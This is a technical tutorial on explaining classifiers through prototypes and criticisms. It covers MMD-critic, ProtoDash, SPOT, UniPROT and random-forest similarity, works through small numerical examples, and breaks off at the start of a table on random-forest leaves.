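# Prototypes and Criticisms: Explaining Classifiers by Example, and How the Examples Are Scored

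## Prototypes, criticisms and what makes two cases alike

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of several classes. A bank might use one to approve or refuse loan applicants, and a postal service might use one to sort images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, derives the sorting rule from training cases, which are past examples labelled with the right class. For the bank, these could be former borrowers with a record of who repaid. The rule may combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and then even its makers cannot say in ordinary words why it refused a particular applicant.

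Example-based explanation shows people cases from the data, whereas many other explanation methods list features with a weight for each. A prototype is a training case that a method picks because it is typical of its class or of the data as a whole. Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, illustrate the idea with loans. A few representative people from the approved group and a few from the refused group give a reader some grasp of the whole population.

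Suppose most refused loan applicants are in their fifties and have heavy debts. A real applicant who fits that description makes a good prototype. If the refused group also includes a 25-year-old with equally heavy debts, a loan officer who saw only the prototype would not know about her. She is a criticism, meaning a training case that the chosen prototypes represent badly. Whether a case is a criticism depends on which prototypes are shown, so she would stop being one if the bank added a young applicant to them.

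A few prototypes per class form a global explanation, which summarizes the cases the classifier puts in each class. Prototypes can also explain a single decision, which is called a local explanation. When the classifier refuses a new applicant, the bank can show him the prototype he most resembles, a typical refused applicant. A counterfactual example is instead the most similar applicant who got the opposite decision. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, that the most similar past case may have received the opposite prediction, and that showing it as a reason in a local explanation only confuses people.

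The phrase "its class" is also ambiguous. It can mean the class that the classifier assigned to the prototype, as in *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), or the true label, as in most older work. For a bank, the people the program turns down can be a rather different group from those who fail to repay, and only the first group directly shows what the program does.

### Why show examples

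The argument for examples comes from psychology, where researchers have long disputed how people sort things into categories. In Eleanor Rosch's work from the 1970s, people average the members of a category they have met into a mental prototype and accept a new item if it is close enough to that prototype, which is why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin. In Medin and Schaffer's context model of 1978, people remember individual members, called exemplars, instead of an average, and compare a new item with all of them. When someone is choosing between categories A and B, the chance that they answer "A" is roughly the item's summed similarity to the remembered As, divided by its summed similarity to the As and Bs together.

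Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, found evidence for both the prototype and exemplar models. Over four experiments they fitted the two models to people's answers at successive stages of learning. With larger, well-separated categories, the prototype model fitted much better early on, but this advantage slowly disappeared. With small, poorly separated categories, the exemplar model fitted better almost from the start. The first experiment also included items much like criticisms. Students sorted six-letter nonsense words into two groups of seven, and for some students each group included one word that shared five of its six letters with the other group's prototype, so anyone who relied on the prototypes alone would misclassify it.

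Computer scientists use this literature somewhat loosely. Rosch's prototype is a mental average, while the prototypes in example-based explanation are real cases, so they are closer in form to Medin and Schaffer's exemplars. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) base much of their case for prototypes on Rosch, but they concede that the promised cognitive gains are still largely unproven in demanding real work.

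Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data, and proposed adding criticisms. In the slides for their talk, Kim and colleagues attributed the problem to people's tendency to over-generalise. A loan officer who sees three indebted fifty-year-olds as prototypes of refused applicants will tend to conclude that all refused applicants are like them.

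### Two meanings of "criticism"

Kim and colleagues used "criticisms" to mean cases that the prototypes fail to capture, but two reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper understood the word differently. In the reviews published online (NIPS, 2016), one summarises the method as finding examples "of where a model performs badly". The other took criticisms to be outliers and complained that the paper made no comparison with existing outlier detectors.

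The confusion persists. Yampolsky and colleagues define critics (their word for criticisms) as points that the prototypes represent poorly, but their introduction describes them as points that deviate from typical model predictions. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data people should label, describes criticisms as samples that do not fit the model well. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* entry combines the two readings in its credit-scoring example, where criticisms are borrowers with unusual but legitimate finances whom the model might misclassify.

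The word "model" probably causes some of the confusion. Kim and colleagues took their inspiration from Bayesian model criticism, in which an analyst looks for places where a fitted model departs from the data. In their method, the set of prototypes takes the place of the fitted model, so a criticism is a case that the prototypes fit badly. A criticism need not have anything to do with a classifier, and the method can run on data for which no classifier exists.

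Being atypical and being misclassified are separate properties. A deep-sea diver with two enormous payments a year and no salary may look like nobody else in the approved group, and the classifier may still correctly approve her. She is a criticism but not an error. A salaried clerk may closely resemble the prototype of the approved applicants and then default. The classifier got him wrong, but a method that looks for badly represented cases will not pick him. The word "criticism" is best kept for people like the diver, and "misclassified case" for people like the clerk. The definitions do not settle whether atypical cases are also misclassified more often, so that has to be tested by experiment.

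### Where the likeness comes from

Whether a case is typical or badly represented depends on a measure of how alike two cases are. Some methods use a similarity, which is high for near-identical cases, and others use a distance, which is low for them. The distance is often 1 minus the similarity.

A measure of how alike two cases are can come from the raw inputs, such as the differences between two applicants' ages, incomes and debts, or between the pixels of two images. It can also come from a neural network's internal features, the long list of numbers the network converts an image into before it decides. Poché and colleagues trace this idea to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. Or it can come from the trained classifier's behaviour, so that two applicants count as alike when the classifier treats them alike. In a random forest, a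 classifier made of many decision trees, that can mean how often two cases end up in the same leaf. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) compares cases by how each would change the model's parameters.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of distance. A classifier refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. It also receives each applicant's age, but age does not affect its output. The raw distance between two applicants is the difference in age plus the difference in debt percentage. The behavioural distance is therefore the difference in debt percentage alone. Here are five applicants the classifier refused.

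| Applicant | Age | Debts (% of income) | Summed raw distance to the others | Summed behavioural distance to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 60 | 145 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 52 | 55 | 73 | 35 |
| D | 55 | 65 | 76 | 35 |
| E | 58 | 70 | 100 | 50 |

By raw distance, C is the best prototype of the refused applicants and A, by far the oddest, is the obvious criticism. By behavioural distance, A is the best prototype. Both results are valid because they describe different things. From C, a loan officer learns that the refused applicants are mostly in their fifties. A's debt is in the middle of the range that the classifier refuses, which shows how the classifier behaves. Poché and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that distances between raw inputs support an analysis of the data but do not seem to carry information about the model's inner workings.

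That argument for measuring likeness through the classifier is not decisive, even when the goal is to explain the classifier. A loan officer who sees only A's file may well conclude that the bank refuses young people, because nothing in the file shows that her age was irrelevant. Karolczak and Stefanowski try to fix this in *Alike Parts* by marking the features that matter both to the case and to its nearest prototype. They multiply each feature's importance scores for the two cases and highlight the features whose product is above average. For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, this highlights size, sweetness and ripeness from among seven features.

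Internal features also need caution, because the network that supplies them may not be the classifier being explained. Kim and colleagues used raw pixels for handwritten digits, but for dog photographs they used features from an image network built by another team, as Jitkrittum (2017) noted in a summary of the 2016 paper. Their dog prototypes therefore describe the photographs as that network encodes them. Kim and colleagues listed as future work measures that depend on the model under study.

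### Choosing the prototypes

The summed distances in the table already amount to a selection method. The case with the smallest sum is the medoid, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) gives as one common definition of a prototype. The method called k-medoids extends this to any number *k* of prototypes. It looks for the set *P* of *k* actual cases that makes the following total as small as possible, where *d* is the distance and each training case *x* counts only its distance to the nearest prototype:

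$$f(P) = \sum_{i} \min_{p \in P} d(x_i, p)$$

With raw distances and *k* = 1, the best prototype for the five applicants is C, with a total distance of 73. With *k* = 2, the best pair is A and either C or D, for a total of 41, so the case that was worst covered before is now a prototype. The better-known k-means method represents a group by its average, which here would be a 48-year-old with debts of 60 per cent, who is not one of the applicants.

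The formula does not set *k*, the number of prototypes. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a credit-loan study that chose two prototypes, but domain experts wanted three or four.

Prototypes can also do some classifying of their own. A nearest-prototype classifier gives a new case *x* the class of whichever prototype lies closest to it:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\min_{l} \min_{z \in P_l} d(x, z)$$

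Here *P*ₗ is the set of prototypes for class *l*. If every training case is a prototype, the rule becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour classification. Researchers use the rule to test a set of prototypes, reasoning that a good summary of the classes should be enough to classify new cases. They may compare the rule's predictions with the true labels, to test how well the prototypes summarise the data, or with the predictions of the classifier being explained, to test how well the prototypes stand in for it.

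Before criticisms came along, the most careful version of all this was the work of Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, which Kim and colleagues later used as a baseline. They began from three wishes. Every training case should have a prototype of its own class nearby, no case should have a prototype of another class nearby, and there should be few prototypes. To make "nearby" exact they fixed a radius and drew a ball of that radius around each candidate. A good prototype of the refused class is then an applicant whose ball takes in many refused applicants and few approved ones. The method minimises

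$$\text{cases left uncovered} + \text{wrong-class coverings} + \lambda \times \text{number of prototypes}$$

They generally set λ to one divided by the number of training cases, so that the number of prototypes only breaks ties. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, and they preferred a greedy method. Each step adds the candidate with the largest gain, which is the number of own-class cases it newly covers, minus the number of other-class cases in its ball, minus λ. The method stops when no candidate has a positive gain.

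The method was tested on 7,291 US Postal Service images of handwritten digits. The first prototype was a "1" whose ball contained 986 images of 1s and four images of other digits. The most accurate solution kept only 7 of the 1,005 images of 1s as prototypes but 661 of the 731 images of 2s, because handwritten 1s vary much less than 2s. K-medoids requires the user to choose the number of prototypes for each class. It also ignores the other classes when it picks them, which gave it an erratic boundary in a simulation with overlapping classes.

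As a nearest-prototype classifier, that solution misclassified 2.49 per cent of the test images, against 3.09 per cent when every training image served as a prototype. Bien and Tibshirani warn that the lowest point on a test curve makes a method look better than it is. These runs used tangent distance, which discounts differences in a digit's thickness and orientation. On six smaller datasets, they compared straight-line distance with city-block distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature, and the choice could change accuracy a good deal. City-block distance cut the error on a heart-disease dataset from 21.1 to 13.3 per cent but raised it on a glass dataset from 36.6 to 47.9 per cent.

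The digit solution contains 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training set, which is too many for a short list that a person could use. After the first 458, every further prototype covers only itself. These 2,914 images are odd specimens that no other prototype covers, yet they are called prototypes just like the "1" that stands for 986 others. Only the coverage count, which Bien and Tibshirani print above the images they display, distinguishes the two kinds. An image that could cover only itself is not selected if its ball also contains a digit of another class, because adding it gains nothing under the formula. MMD-critic, the method that Kim and colleagues proposed, picks typical cases and badly covered ones in separate steps and presents them as separate groups.

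## MMD-critic: choosing typical and atypical cases by comparing distributions

MMD-critic takes its approach from statistical model criticism. The term comes from George Box, who asked how surprising the observed data would be if the model and the analyst's prior beliefs were right. Andrew Gelman and colleagues later promoted a check in which the analyst generates artificial data from the fitted model and sees whether the real data look unusual by comparison on some statistic, such as the largest value. The check's weakness is that it depends on the statistic chosen, because a model can match the data on one statistic and fail badly on another.

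*Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) removed the need for the analyst to make that choice. Its procedure searches a very large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the real data and the generated data. This difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the function is called the witness function. At any point, the witness function compares how densely the real and generated cases are packed nearby, so it shows where the model puts too many cases and where it puts too few.

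Lloyd and Ghahramani tried the test on Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, which include two outliers. A bell curve fitted to all 66 was too wide, and the witness function showed that it put too little probability in the centre and too much on either side. They then refitted the curve without the two outliers. The new curve could not account for those measurements, yet the test detected no significant discrepancy (the p-value was about 0.5). Lloyd and Ghahramani explain that, with the smooth measure of similarity they use, the test detects "dense" discrepancies, where many cases are missing or surplus. It detects outliers only when they have distorted the fitted model.

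They also examined neural networks that generate handwritten digits. One set of pictures showed digits that the networks generated too often, and another showed digits they generated too rarely. The first set revealed consistent mistakes in one type of network, such as drawing a 0 when the label was 7.

Kim and colleagues kept this method but replaced the artificial data with a small set of cases from the dataset itself. The best prototypes are the set whose distribution is closest to that of the full data. They choose the criticisms using the witness function, which shows where the prototypes and the full data still differ.

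### Comparing a few cases with all of them

The calculation needs only a similarity for every pair of cases. Statisticians call a similarity of the right mathematical kind a kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows:

$$k(x, y) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2)$$

The number γ sets how fast it falls. For *n* cases *x* and *m* prototypes *z*, the squared MMD is

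$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j)$$

The squared MMD is the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between the data and the prototypes, plus the average similarity within the prototypes. It is zero when the prototypes are the whole dataset.

This example uses five invented cases to show every step. They are unrelated to the five loan applicants in the earlier table. The last column gives each case's average similarity to all five cases, including itself.

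| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.26 |

A, B and C form a cluster with B in the middle, D is somewhat apart, and E is almost alone. The average of all 25 entries is 0.48. If B is the only prototype, the squared MMD is 0.48 − 2 × 0.64 + 1 = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.36 for A, 0.44 for C, 0.64 for D and 0.96 for E, so B is the best single prototype.

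### Relevance and redundancy

The average similarity within the data does not depend on the prototypes. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the squared MMD from it and maximise what remains, for a set *S* of at most a fixed number of prototypes:

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{p \in S} \mu_p - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{p \in S}\sum_{q \in S} k(x_p, x_q)$$

Here *m* is the number of prototypes in *S*, and μ is a prototype's average similarity to the data, as in the last column of the table above. The first term measures relevance and is high when the prototypes resemble the data. The second measures redundancy and is high when the prototypes resemble each other. With B already chosen, the candidates for the second prototype compare as follows.

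| Second prototype | Relevance | Redundancy | Objective | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| C | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| D | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

A is the most relevant candidate, but it repeats B (their similarity is 0.8). The method instead picks D, which is less typical but adds more.

If the user asks for a third prototype, the method picks C, which lowers the squared MMD to 0.07. C is very similar to B, but it helps because every prototype has equal weight in the formula. A, B and C form a cluster containing three of the five cases, so one prototype out of three would underrepresent it.

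### What the guarantee requires

Real datasets have too many possible sets of prototypes to try them all. For example, there are roughly 10³² ways to pick ten prototypes from the 7,291 US Postal Service digits. MMD-critic therefore searches greedily, as in the example above, starting with an empty set and adding at each step the case that raises the objective most.

Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best possible value if the function being maximised gives 0 for the empty set, never falls as the set grows, and is submodular. Submodular means that adding a given case helps less as the set grows.

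Kim and colleagues proved that their objective belongs to this class when the kernel meets certain conditions. Every case must have the same similarity to itself, call it *k*\*, and this must exceed the sum of its similarities to all the other cases. No two different cases may have a similarity above

$$\frac{k^*}{n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3}$$

For five cases this limit is 1/162, or about 0.006, whereas A and B have a similarity of 0.8. For 7,291 digits the limit is about 1 in 388 billion. A Gaussian kernel with a large enough γ meets the limit, but only by treating every image as almost totally unlike every other. All sets of prototypes of a given size then get nearly the same score, and the choice between them depends on tiny differences.

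The guarantee also has a gap at the first step, because the theorem covers only functions that never fall as prototypes are added. Under the stated conditions, a single prototype out of five scores at most 2/5 × (1 + 4/162) − 1, or about −0.59, while the empty set scores 0. From one prototype upwards, the proof does show that the objective keeps rising. In the example, where the kernel conditions fail, greedy search still finds the best of the ten possible pairs. The case for greedy search on real data rests more on results like this than on the 63 per cent guarantee.

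### From the witness function to criticisms

Once the prototypes are fixed, the witness function gives each case its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j)$$

The value is positive when the data are denser around the case than the prototypes are, and negative when the prototypes are denser. The table gives the values with B as the only prototype and with both B and D.

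| Case | Average similarity to the data | Witness, prototype B | Witness, prototypes B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.64 | (prototype) | (prototype) |
| C | 0.52 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.02 | (prototype) |
| E | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

MMD-critic ignores the sign. It chooses the set *C* of criticisms, from the cases that are not prototypes, that maximises

$$\sum_{l \in C} |f(x_l)| + \log \det K_{C,C}$$

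where *K* with the subscript *C*,*C* is the table of similarities among the criticisms themselves. With B and D as prototypes, E has the largest absolute value and becomes the criticism. That fits the ordinary sense of the word, since E resembles neither prototype.

The log-determinant term spreads the criticisms out. For two criticisms with similarity *s* it equals log(1 − *s*²), which is 0 when *s* is 0 and falls without limit as the two become identical. Suppose B is the only prototype and the user wants two criticisms. C and A would be chosen on absolute witness values alone, with a total of 0.52, but both are close neighbours of B. Their similarity to each other is 0.6, so the term lowers their score by 0.45 to 0.07. C and E have a similarity of 0, so their score stays at 0.34 and they are chosen instead.

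DEEL's *MMDCritic*, a documentation page for a software library of explanation methods, still describes choosing prototypes and choosing criticisms as two separate objectives.

### Over-represented cases

C is the first criticism in that pair, and it would be the only one if the method chose a single criticism, because its witness value has the largest absolute value, 0.28, when B is the sole prototype. But C's similarity to B is 0.8, so a person who sees B already has a good idea of C. The witness value at C is far from zero because a single prototype puts all the weight at B, making the area around B denser in the prototype distribution than in the data. A rule that kept the sign of the witness value and chose the highest would pick E, at 0.06.

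Taking the absolute value therefore puts two kinds of case in one list. Kim and colleagues' definition of a criticism fits E but not C, which the prototypes capture and overrepresent. Someone who sees C labelled a "criticism" will look for a feature that sets it apart from B and may well invent one. Lloyd and Ghahramani avoided this by showing surplus and missing digits separately. In the five-case example, adding a second prototype removes the problem by shrinking the largest negative value to −0.04. The problem is most likely to matter when there are very few prototypes, which is also when people can most easily look at all of them. The word "criticism" is safest for cases with a positive witness value.

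Even with the sign kept, a high witness value is not the same as being an outlier. In the example, E's similarity to itself is one of five entries and contributes 0.20 of its average of 0.26. Among 7,291 digits, the same entry contributes about 0.0001. A digit that resembles nothing else would then have a witness value of almost zero, because its average similarity to both the data and the prototypes is close to zero. Large positive values go to groups of cases that the prototypes miss, which matches what Lloyd and Ghahramani found with Newcomb's outliers. The log-determinant term favours isolated cases because it penalises criticisms that resemble each other. It may be the main reason why isolated cases appear among the criticisms at all.

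The witness function is less reliable for high-dimensional data because it is the difference between two estimates of how densely the cases are packed, and these vary greatly when each case has many features. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) repeats the warning that the estimate works badly in high dimensions. Lloyd and Ghahramani reduced their digits to two dimensions before computing the witness function, while Kim and colleagues used all the pixels of each digit and 2,048 numbers for each dog photograph.

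### Digits and dogs

The digit test measured only the prototypes. Kim and colleagues used the selected digits as a nearest-prototype classifier on the US Postal Service images and plotted its test error for up to about 4,000 prototypes. They compared MMD-critic with k-medoids and Bien and Tibshirani's ball-covering method, and ran MMD-critic with two kernels. The "global" kernel is the ordinary Gaussian kernel. The "local" kernel sets the similarity of any two digits from different classes to 0, so the method in effect summarises each class separately.

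They describe the results as comparable to the baselines or better, with the global kernel slightly ahead of the local one. The advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes, where the error fell fastest, and these matter most to a user who wants a short list. The comparison is published as a graph with an error scale from 4 to 18 per cent, and it uses a plain pixel distance, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 2.49 per cent that Bien and Tibshirani reached with tangent distance.

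The local kernel depends on the class labels, so using it with the test images' own labels would classify every image perfectly. A reviewer raised this, and the published paper explains that the global kernel was always used for the test images.

The image evidence for the criticisms comes from visual inspection. In a random selection of the digits, Kim and colleagues saw prototypes that covered the common ways of writing each digit and criticisms that were clearly outliers. They also ran MMD-critic on photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in motion for one breed, and dogs in costumes for the other, which they call unusual but "potentially frequent".

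Costumed dogs are a good example of a missed group. Many owners dress up their dogs, so these pictures may form a small cluster that no typical portrait represents. A black-and-white photograph differs from the others in how it was taken, even if the dog is ordinary. Both kinds of picture count as criticisms, but that doesn't show whether a classifier would get them wrong.

### The missing comparison with outlier detectors

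The reviewer who wanted a comparison with outlier detectors pointed out that every baseline in the paper by Kim and colleagues selected prototypes, so the baselines could be considered "straw-men". Another reviewer suspected that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped the four participants in the pilot study just as much.

The five cases show why the comparison would be informative. A simple outlier detector could pick the case with the lowest average similarity to the rest, which is E. MMD-critic also picks E when the prototypes are B and D. But if the prototypes were B and E, the witness function would be highest at D (0.17), with A just behind (0.16), while the detector would still pick E, which the user has already seen. The best argument for having a separate method is that MMD-critic's choice depends on the prototypes. Kim and colleagues had not run experiments to test how often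 the difference matters on real data or whether people notice it.

Kim and colleagues accepted the point. The slides for their talk list two kinds of future work, which are experiments with people to compare MMD-critic with outlier methods, and rules for deciding how many prototypes and criticisms to show. Both the talk and the paper name the effect of the kernel as an open question. The paper's other suggestions for future work are weaker conditions for the 63 per cent guarantee, larger datasets and a larger user study.

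Later comparisons did test criticisms, but against MMD-critic's rather than an outlier detector's. *MARGIN* (2017) links similar cases in a graph, removes each case together with its neighbours, and measures how much the MMD changes when that case is put back. It compared the two methods by training classifiers on their criticisms alone. Those trained on MARGIN's criticisms made significantly more errors on test data than those trained on MMD-critic's. *MARGIN* counts a higher error as a sign of better criticisms, since a classifier should learn less from atypical cases. But blurred or mislabelled images would also raise the error, so a high error does not distinguish them from unusual cases that are worth a person's attention.

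*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) picks prototypes and criticisms by counting the small adversarial changes to an image needed to alter the classifier's decision. In its user study, people who saw prototypes and criticisms chosen this way scored 57.06 per cent on average, against 50.64 per cent with MMD-critic's. People who saw only MMD-critic's prototypes scored 53.18 per cent, so adding its criticisms did not help in this study, although the gap is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

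### ProtoDash: weighted prototypes

MMD-critic treats all prototypes as equally important, which is why it spent its third choice on C. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, instead give each prototype a weight of zero or more. They argue that a negative weight would confuse people, since it is odd to call a case a prototype and then count it against itself. Their method, ProtoDash, maximises

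$$l(w) = \sum_{j} w_j \mu_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j)$$

where μ is a case's average similarity to the data, the last column of the first table. At each step ProtoDash adds the case with the largest value of

$$\mu_j - \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, k(x_j, x_i)$$

and then recomputes all the weights. This expression is the witness function with weighted prototypes and with its sign kept. The next prototype in ProtoDash is therefore the case that a signed witness function would mark as the worst represented so far, in other words the next criticism.

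On the five cases, ProtoDash also starts with B and D, with weights of about 0.56 and 0.20. The squared MMD is 0.04, compared with 0.12 with equal weights. B's larger weight reflects the size of its cluster, so ProtoDash chooses E third instead of C. The weights become 0.54 for B, 0.19 for D and 0.13 for E, and the squared MMD falls to 0.02.

Prototypes and criticisms thus come from a single list. Gurumoorthy and colleagues define criticisms as the examples farthest from the prototypes or with the least weight. Both descriptions fit E here, but they can fit different examples. If A took third place instead, its weight would be only 0.09, less than E's, because B already represents most of what A would. So a low weight can mean that a case is odd or that it is redundant.

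The weights also allow any symmetric positive definite kernel, with no limit on how similar two cases may be. But the objective is then only weakly submodular, so the guarantee is 1 − e^(−γ), where γ measures how close the objective comes to full submodularity and is unrelated to the γ in the Gaussian kernel. This guarantee applies to a slower version that checks the full gain of every candidate. ProtoDash itself has a somewhat looser bound, but the two methods gave almost indistinguishable results.

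The main experiments test how well prototypes from one dataset can represent another. A retailer had data on about 80 million customers, including about 2 million in its loyalty programme. ProtoDash picked about 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the loyalty group, and a model trained on these customers and the loyalty members predicted spending better than one trained on all customers. Of the 100 regular customers with the highest weights, 83 joined the programme the following year.

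In a second test, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the researchers chose 200 prototypes from a balanced set of images to represent a series of targets in which one digit became increasingly common. When the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash chose that digit almost exclusively, while MMD-critic's choice did not change with the target. This is an advantage for matching one dataset to another, but it is little evidence of which method summarises a single dataset better. When the digits were evenly mixed, ProtoDash did slightly worse than k-medoids. The researchers again judged the criticisms from pictures and thought ProtoDash's 0s looked much worse than MMD-critic's, which counts in ProtoDash's favour because criticisms are meant to be atypical.

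ProtoDash resolved the question of the kernel condition but not the outlier question, because none of the five methods it was compared with was an outlier detector.

### SPOT: moving cases to prototypes

Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, object to the MMD itself. It compares the averages of two sets, and in an average the individual cases disappear. They replace it with optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other. Because SPOT learns the prototypes' weights as well, the cheapest plan is simple. Every case goes to its most similar prototype, and the score is

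$$f(P) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j \max_{i \in P} S_{ij}$$

where *S* is the similarity between a prototype and a case, and *q* is the importance of each case, normally 1/*n*. A prototype's weight is the share of the cases that go to it. When prototypes and data come from the same dataset, this is the k-medoids objective. It is submodular whatever the similarities, so greedy search has the full 1 − 1/e guarantee without any condition on the kernel.

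The choice of objective changes which cases count as prototypes. On the five cases, SPOT also picks B first, for a score of 0.64. Adding D would raise the score to 0.76 and adding E would raise it to 0.80, so SPOT picks E second, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for B. MMD-critic presents E as atypical, but for SPOT it is one of the two best representatives of the data. E is not really typical, and SPOT selects it because no other case can represent it.

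SPOT then picks criticisms in a separate step, using a witness function like that of Kim and colleagues. The new objective therefore affects the prototypes directly and the criticisms only indirectly.

SPOT's prototypes made more accurate nearest-prototype classifiers than those of ProtoDash and MMD-critic on MNIST, the Postal Service digits and ImageNet. SPOT also found its prototypes faster, taking 55 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash. The accuracy gap was widest in twelve tasks where prototypes from one source of images, such as an online shop, were used to classify images from another, such as a webcam. SPOT averaged 86.3 per cent on these tasks, MMD-critic 73.0 and ProtoDash 72.1.

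Part of that gap arises because SPOT can shift its prototypes towards the new images. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues added the same step to MMD-critic, its average rose to 77.4 per cent. ProtoDash's lead over MMD-critic disappeared in these tasks, so weights do not always produce better prototypes.

### UniPROT: back to equal weights

Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uniform Prototype Selection via Partial Optimal Transport with Submodular Guarantees* that weighted prototypes are hard to interpret, because a reader has to remember that one picture may count ten times as much as the next. They add that the problem is worst for rare classes, whose prototypes typically get low weights and have little influence on the score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found that k-medoids consistently produced very uneven weights.

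UniPROT, the method of Chanda and colleagues, uses optimal transport but requires each of the *k* prototypes to represent the same share of the data. With this constraint, the natural objective has increasing returns, the opposite of submodularity, so greedy search has no guarantee. Chanda and colleagues therefore loosen one constraint while the set is growing. Each prototype must still send out its full share, but the cases need not all receive theirs until the set reaches *k* prototypes. The loosened objective is submodular and has the same solution at the full size, which restores the 1 − 1/e guarantee.

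They report that equal weights improved the representation of rare classes in unbalanced image-classification tests without reducing accuracy on the common classes. Equal weights also improved results when they used the method to choose training data for large language models.

Equal weights do not always favour rare cases, however. With two prototypes for the five cases, each has to represent two and a half. B and E together score 0.66, because E has to represent cases that hardly resemble it. B and D score 0.70, so UniPROT chooses the same pair as MMD-critic, and E is left out again. With only a few prototypes, equal weighting will pass over a lone case that SPOT would include with a small weight. The reported gains are for rare classes, which contain many similar cases and so can fill an equal share far more easily than a single outlier can.

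The disagreement over weights is partly about how they affect readers. Gurumoorthy and colleagues think weights help people interpret prototypes by showing which ones matter most, while Chanda and colleagues expect them to distort people's impressions. Neither group tested this by showing people weighted and unweighted prototypes. The argument for equal weights is based on general research on perception, while the argument for unequal weights is based mainly on prediction accuracy and the opinions of a few experts.

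## Random forests: taking the measure of likeness from the classifier

Kim and colleagues left for future work a measure of likeness that depends on the classifier. A random forest produces one as a by-product. It classifies cases by sorting them into groups, so the number of times two cases land in the same group measures how alike they are according to that classifier.

### Trees, samples and leaves

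A decision tree puts a case through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of income, until the case reaches an end point, or leaf. The algorithm that builds the tree chooses each test to separate the classes as well as possible. For classification, it usually keeps adding tests until each leaf contains training cases of only one class. A random forest contains hundreds of these trees. They differ because the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features at each test and builds each tree from a new sample of the training cases. It draws each sample with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, so some cases occur several times and others not at all. Each tree votes for the class of the leaf that a case reaches, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes.

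On average, a tree's sample includes about 63.2 per cent of the training cases, according to *Random-Forest-Induced Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Learning* (2026). These are the tree's in-bag cases, and the rest are its out-of-bag cases. The tree's vote on an out-of-bag case is a genuine prediction, because that case played no part in building the tree. *Random Forests for Regression and Classification*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a case that is out of bag in 339 of 1,000 trees. Of those trees, 283 vote for class 1 and 56 for class 2, so the forest's out-of-bag prediction is class 1.

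Two cases in the same leaf had the same result on every test leading to it. The tests mostly use features that help to separate the classes, so two applicants of very different ages can share most of their leaves if the forest does not rely on age. Applicants with only slightly different debts may rarely share a leaf if an important threshold falls between those amounts. Tests also work the same way for numbers and categories, so nobody has to decide how many pounds of income equal the difference between renting and owning a home.

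Irrelevant features still have some effect on a forest. Sometimes the random handful of features available at a split contains nothing useful, and the algorithm splits the cases on noise. These splits count towards the measure of likeness, as they should, because they are part of the classifier. Two cases can also get the same prediction without sharing a leaf. If the forest rejects one applicant for her debts and another for his missed payments, they may never end up in the same leaf.

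### Three ways to count shared leaves

In an invented example, a forest has three trees and a bank has five applicants. The bank refused Ann, Bob and Cara and approved Dev and Eve. Each tree has two leaves, and the table lists every applicant who lands in each leaf, whether or not that tree was trained on them.

| Tree | Sample | Out of bag | One leaf | Other leaf |
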